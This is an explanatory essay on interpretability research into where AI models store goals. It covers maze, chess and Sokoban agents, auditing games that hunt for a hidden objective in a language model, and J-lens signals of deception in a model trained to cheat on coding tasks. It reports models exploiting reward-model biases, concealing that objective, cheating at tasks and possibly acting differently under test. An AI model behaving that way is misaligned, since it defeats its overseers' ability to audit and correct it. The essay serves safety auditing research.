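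If this worked, it would remove the risk that training produces a model with a goal its developers never intended. Developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth considers the method too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. An auditor who only wants to know a model's goal could read the target without changing it, but this would still require three things to be true.

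The model has to contain a general search process, which can look for ways to reach many different targets. In the comments on Wentworth's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the systems we care about will have one. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs heuristics, or learned shortcuts, to suggest good ones. It might then compare ten plans or a million, but most of the work would go into finding those candidates. If the shortcuts suit only the old target, giving the search a new one may not be enough.

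Wentworth replies that a search process can produce its own shortcuts. A standard method called A* ranks each unfinished route by

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. In a maze, the search can calculate h by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance to the target. The same rule works for any target square, so nobody has to change the shortcut when they change the target.

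Another commenter gives chess as a harder case. The chess program Stockfish relies on shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be little help, and it would probably have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Others reply that a system with only such specialised shortcuts wouldn't be generally intelligent. That seems right, but people are generally intelligent and still much better at some tasks than others, so a retargeted model might pursue its new goal badly. Investigators would also have to be able to recognise a search process. *Searching for Search*, another post about this idea, warns that we don't know what "search" covers or which algorithms to expect in a network.

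The target also has to be in a separate place. Shah points out that a model might use its search process as a tool for one small problem after another. The target would then keep changing, and some other part of the model would set it. Wentworth would leave these smaller searches alone and replace only the target of the outermost search, which calls the others. Shah accepts that this could work in a model with that structure, but expects real systems to be more specialised.

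Wentworth also argues from what people can do. One colleague's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This is good evidence that people can apply the same abilities to almost any task, but weaker evidence that their deeper goals are in a slot, because someone might do all these tasks for money, friendship or habit.

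Finally, investigators must be able to identify the concepts that make up the target. Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that different minds studying the same world tend to form similar concepts. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a model's concept of what people care about could be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects that investigators would probably have to write the target in the model's own concepts because they wouldn't find it already there as a single concept, and guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values".

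A model's bad goal might be a mixture of things that happened to earn reward in training, and people might have no word for that mixture. An auditor using a tool that describes activations in words could then miss the goal or mistake it for something simpler.

### A mouse that sometimes wants cheese

In simple games, researchers know the possible targets. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

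The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An efficient planner would consider only the number of steps, so the mouse seems to pursue cheese that looks close.

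About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of the channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes, which changed the mouse's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

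They could also redirect the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768, at the point on the grid that matched a chosen square. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability pᵢ of each step on the direct path to that square and calculated

score = ( p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ )^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

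The target was therefore partly separable from the machinery that moves the mouse towards it. But the channels may represent only where the cheese is, not that the mouse should pursue it. If so, changing them could redirect the mouse without changing its goal, just as moving a restaurant's sign can redirect a hungry person without changing what that person wants.

Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the activations, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding it didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. It probably would have if the difference represented how much the mouse wanted the cheese.

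Mini and colleagues could separately strengthen the network's tendency to move toward the corner. When they did this and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both edits worked. They conclude that the network has several goals, each active in different contexts. This fits the view that a network's goals are a set of tendencies better than the view that it stores one goal in a single place.

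### Looking ahead in chess

The one obvious goal in chess is to win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but in the study the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

The network is a transformer that gives each of the 64 squares its own position, so the researchers could change its activations one square at a time. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker one couldn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then wins by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

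| Change to the network | Effect on the right first move |
|---|---|
| Replace the activation at the third move's square in layer 10 | A 50% chance would fall to 13% on average |
| Replace the activation at the most important unrelated square | A 50% chance would fall to 37% on average |
| Stop one attention head from bringing information from the third move's square to the first move's | A 50% chance would fall to 18% or lower in over 10% of puzzles |
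| Stop the heads that follow the third move's type of piece from reading its square | A 50% chance would fall to 18% or lower in 60% of puzzles |

(The researchers measured changes in log-odds, which the table converts for a move that starts at 50%. "Unrelated" leaves out the first move's square and the one they had altered to create the replacement activations.)

A simple probe could identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network. The researchers also found 78 attention heads that follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. These heads are machinery that could help with many plans, while the future moves are the content of a particular plan. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines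 of play, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

None of this located a place where the network stores the aim of winning. The interventions made it worse at finding the winning move but didn't give it a different aim. The network might have no separately stored aim if training built the value of winning into the shortcuts that suggest moves.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found that the network's planning doesn't always determine its choice. They read out which move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the move read out from an earlier layer was right but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles, and representations of the winning line still affected the output. In 97% of them, the network's separate estimate of who will win also favoured the right move over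 the one it chose.

The right move that the network rejected was usually risky. It was part of a line with a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. Late layers gave more weight to concepts such as king safety. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

Here the planner was separate from something that resembles a goal, but not in the way Wentworth hoped. The preference for safety acted after the planner had found its answer, often in the last feed-forward layer, and wasn't a target that the planner used. An auditor who had read only the planned moves would have predicted the wrong move.

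### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good, and the player has to plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

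They would call the agent a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained simple probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the agent's activations than similar probes did from the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

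Bush and colleagues could watch these plans develop. In one example, the agent started with an obvious route, found that it wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. It extended plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. By changing the plan representations, the researchers could make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation in a similar network that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Someone who saw only its behaviour could easily mistake this for indecision.

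Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained part of the machinery. Certain channels hold the plan. A high activation at a square in one of these channels means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. Fixed weights called kernels extend the plan from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which the kernels pass back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets another route take over.

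Machinery and content are easier to separate here than in the maze or in chess, because researchers can read a plan in some channels and see which weights extend it. But the plan is distinct from the goal it serves. The agent reads the target squares from the board, and the tendency to push boxes onto them seems to be part of how the kernels build plans. Researchers could send a box along a different route by editing the plan, but they would probably have to change the weights to make the agent keep boxes off the targets in every level.

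### Four teams and a hidden objective

Language models have no board to mark a target on, so researchers have tested whether people can find a goal that someone else has hidden in one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits supposed biases in reward models. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it, without knowing how it had been trained.

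| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights and training data | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model misbehave. Marks and colleagues also found that the model revealed some of the biases when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep the secret had less effect.

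The audit showed that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. It can't show how much the weights helped, because the teams that had them also had the training data, which included the documents about the biases. Later, AI agents that could search those documents did just as well without a natural language autoencoder as with one. If a goal arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

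### A goal or thoughts about one

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a simpler test on the same model. Researchers gave it ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" and a request for a banana bread recipe, and used the J-lens at the start of each answer. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. The two words were most common where one of the biases applied, as in the recipe, since the model tends to add chocolate to recipes. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't show them even in the model that had it.

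The researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the other words in the lists were typical of a chatbot, such as "assistant" and "prompt". An auditor with no suspicions might have missed "bias" among them, and wouldn't have learned from it that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

They also tested the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, at four stages of training. For example, they asked for a program to check credit card numbers, made the reply begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens:

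| Stage of training | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Before any documents about cheating | Almost none |
| After the documents | Many |
| After rewards for coding tasks, when it had learned to cheat | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

The words appeared before any reward had taught the model to cheat, so it is hard to treat them as a goal. They might stand for what the model had read about cheating, or for a belief about what kind of AI it is. Their increase after the rewards is better evidence that they are related to its behaviour.

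Another experiment in the same paper shows that a thought about a preference can have little effect on behaviour. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and started its reply with the option it liked less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they started its reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

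Researchers could test the hidden objective more directly by removing the directions for "reward" and "bias" and asking again for a banana bread recipe. If the chocolate disappeared, the model probably uses those states to choose ingredients. If the model still added chocolate, the researchers would have found only a thought about the goal, or one of several states that can produce the same behaviour. Replacing "reward" with another target would be a stronger test, since a general planner should then find ways to achieve the new target. The reported evidence supports using the J-lens to screen models for signs of trouble, but it doesn't show where a goal is stored.

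### Goals that outlast a run

If someone asks a model to book a train ticket, getting the ticket becomes its goal for that conversation. Like other control state, this goal exists only in the activations, although the model may be able to reconstruct it from the text. A tendency to favour one railway company in every conversation must be in the weights, unless the model reads it each time from a prompt or saved notes. That tendency may not show up in the activations when someone asks for help with a poem.

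Suppose a harmful tendency shows up only after a trigger that occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that an auditor sees the trigger at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. To reach 95%, they would have to read about 30,000. Even if the trigger appeared, a tool would still have to detect the tendency, and the model might not show it if the conversation looked like a test.

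The two models with implanted faults differ in how widely signs of the fault appear. In the model that pleases reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens even when the question was a simple sum, so almost any conversation would have provided a clue. The coding model showed no signs on prompts unrelated to code. An auditor who tested it only on ordinary conversations would have found nothing in the J-lens, however many they read. It isn't known which pattern a naturally occurring goal would resemble more.

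Auditors can improve their chances by deliberately varying the context and seeing what changes the model's choices. Mini and colleagues used this method to find that distance affects whether the mouse goes for the cheese, which they could not have learned from one maze. Auditors can also compare a model before and after a stage of training, as with the coding model, to learn when a tendency appeared.

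Some goals may be recognisable only from patterns across many runs. When a model plays a quiet move instead of a winning sacrifice in a single chess puzzle, it looks like an ordinary mistake. Sandmann and colleagues found the model's preference for safety by comparing thousands of these mistakes, then tested it by changing the activations that seemed to encode it.
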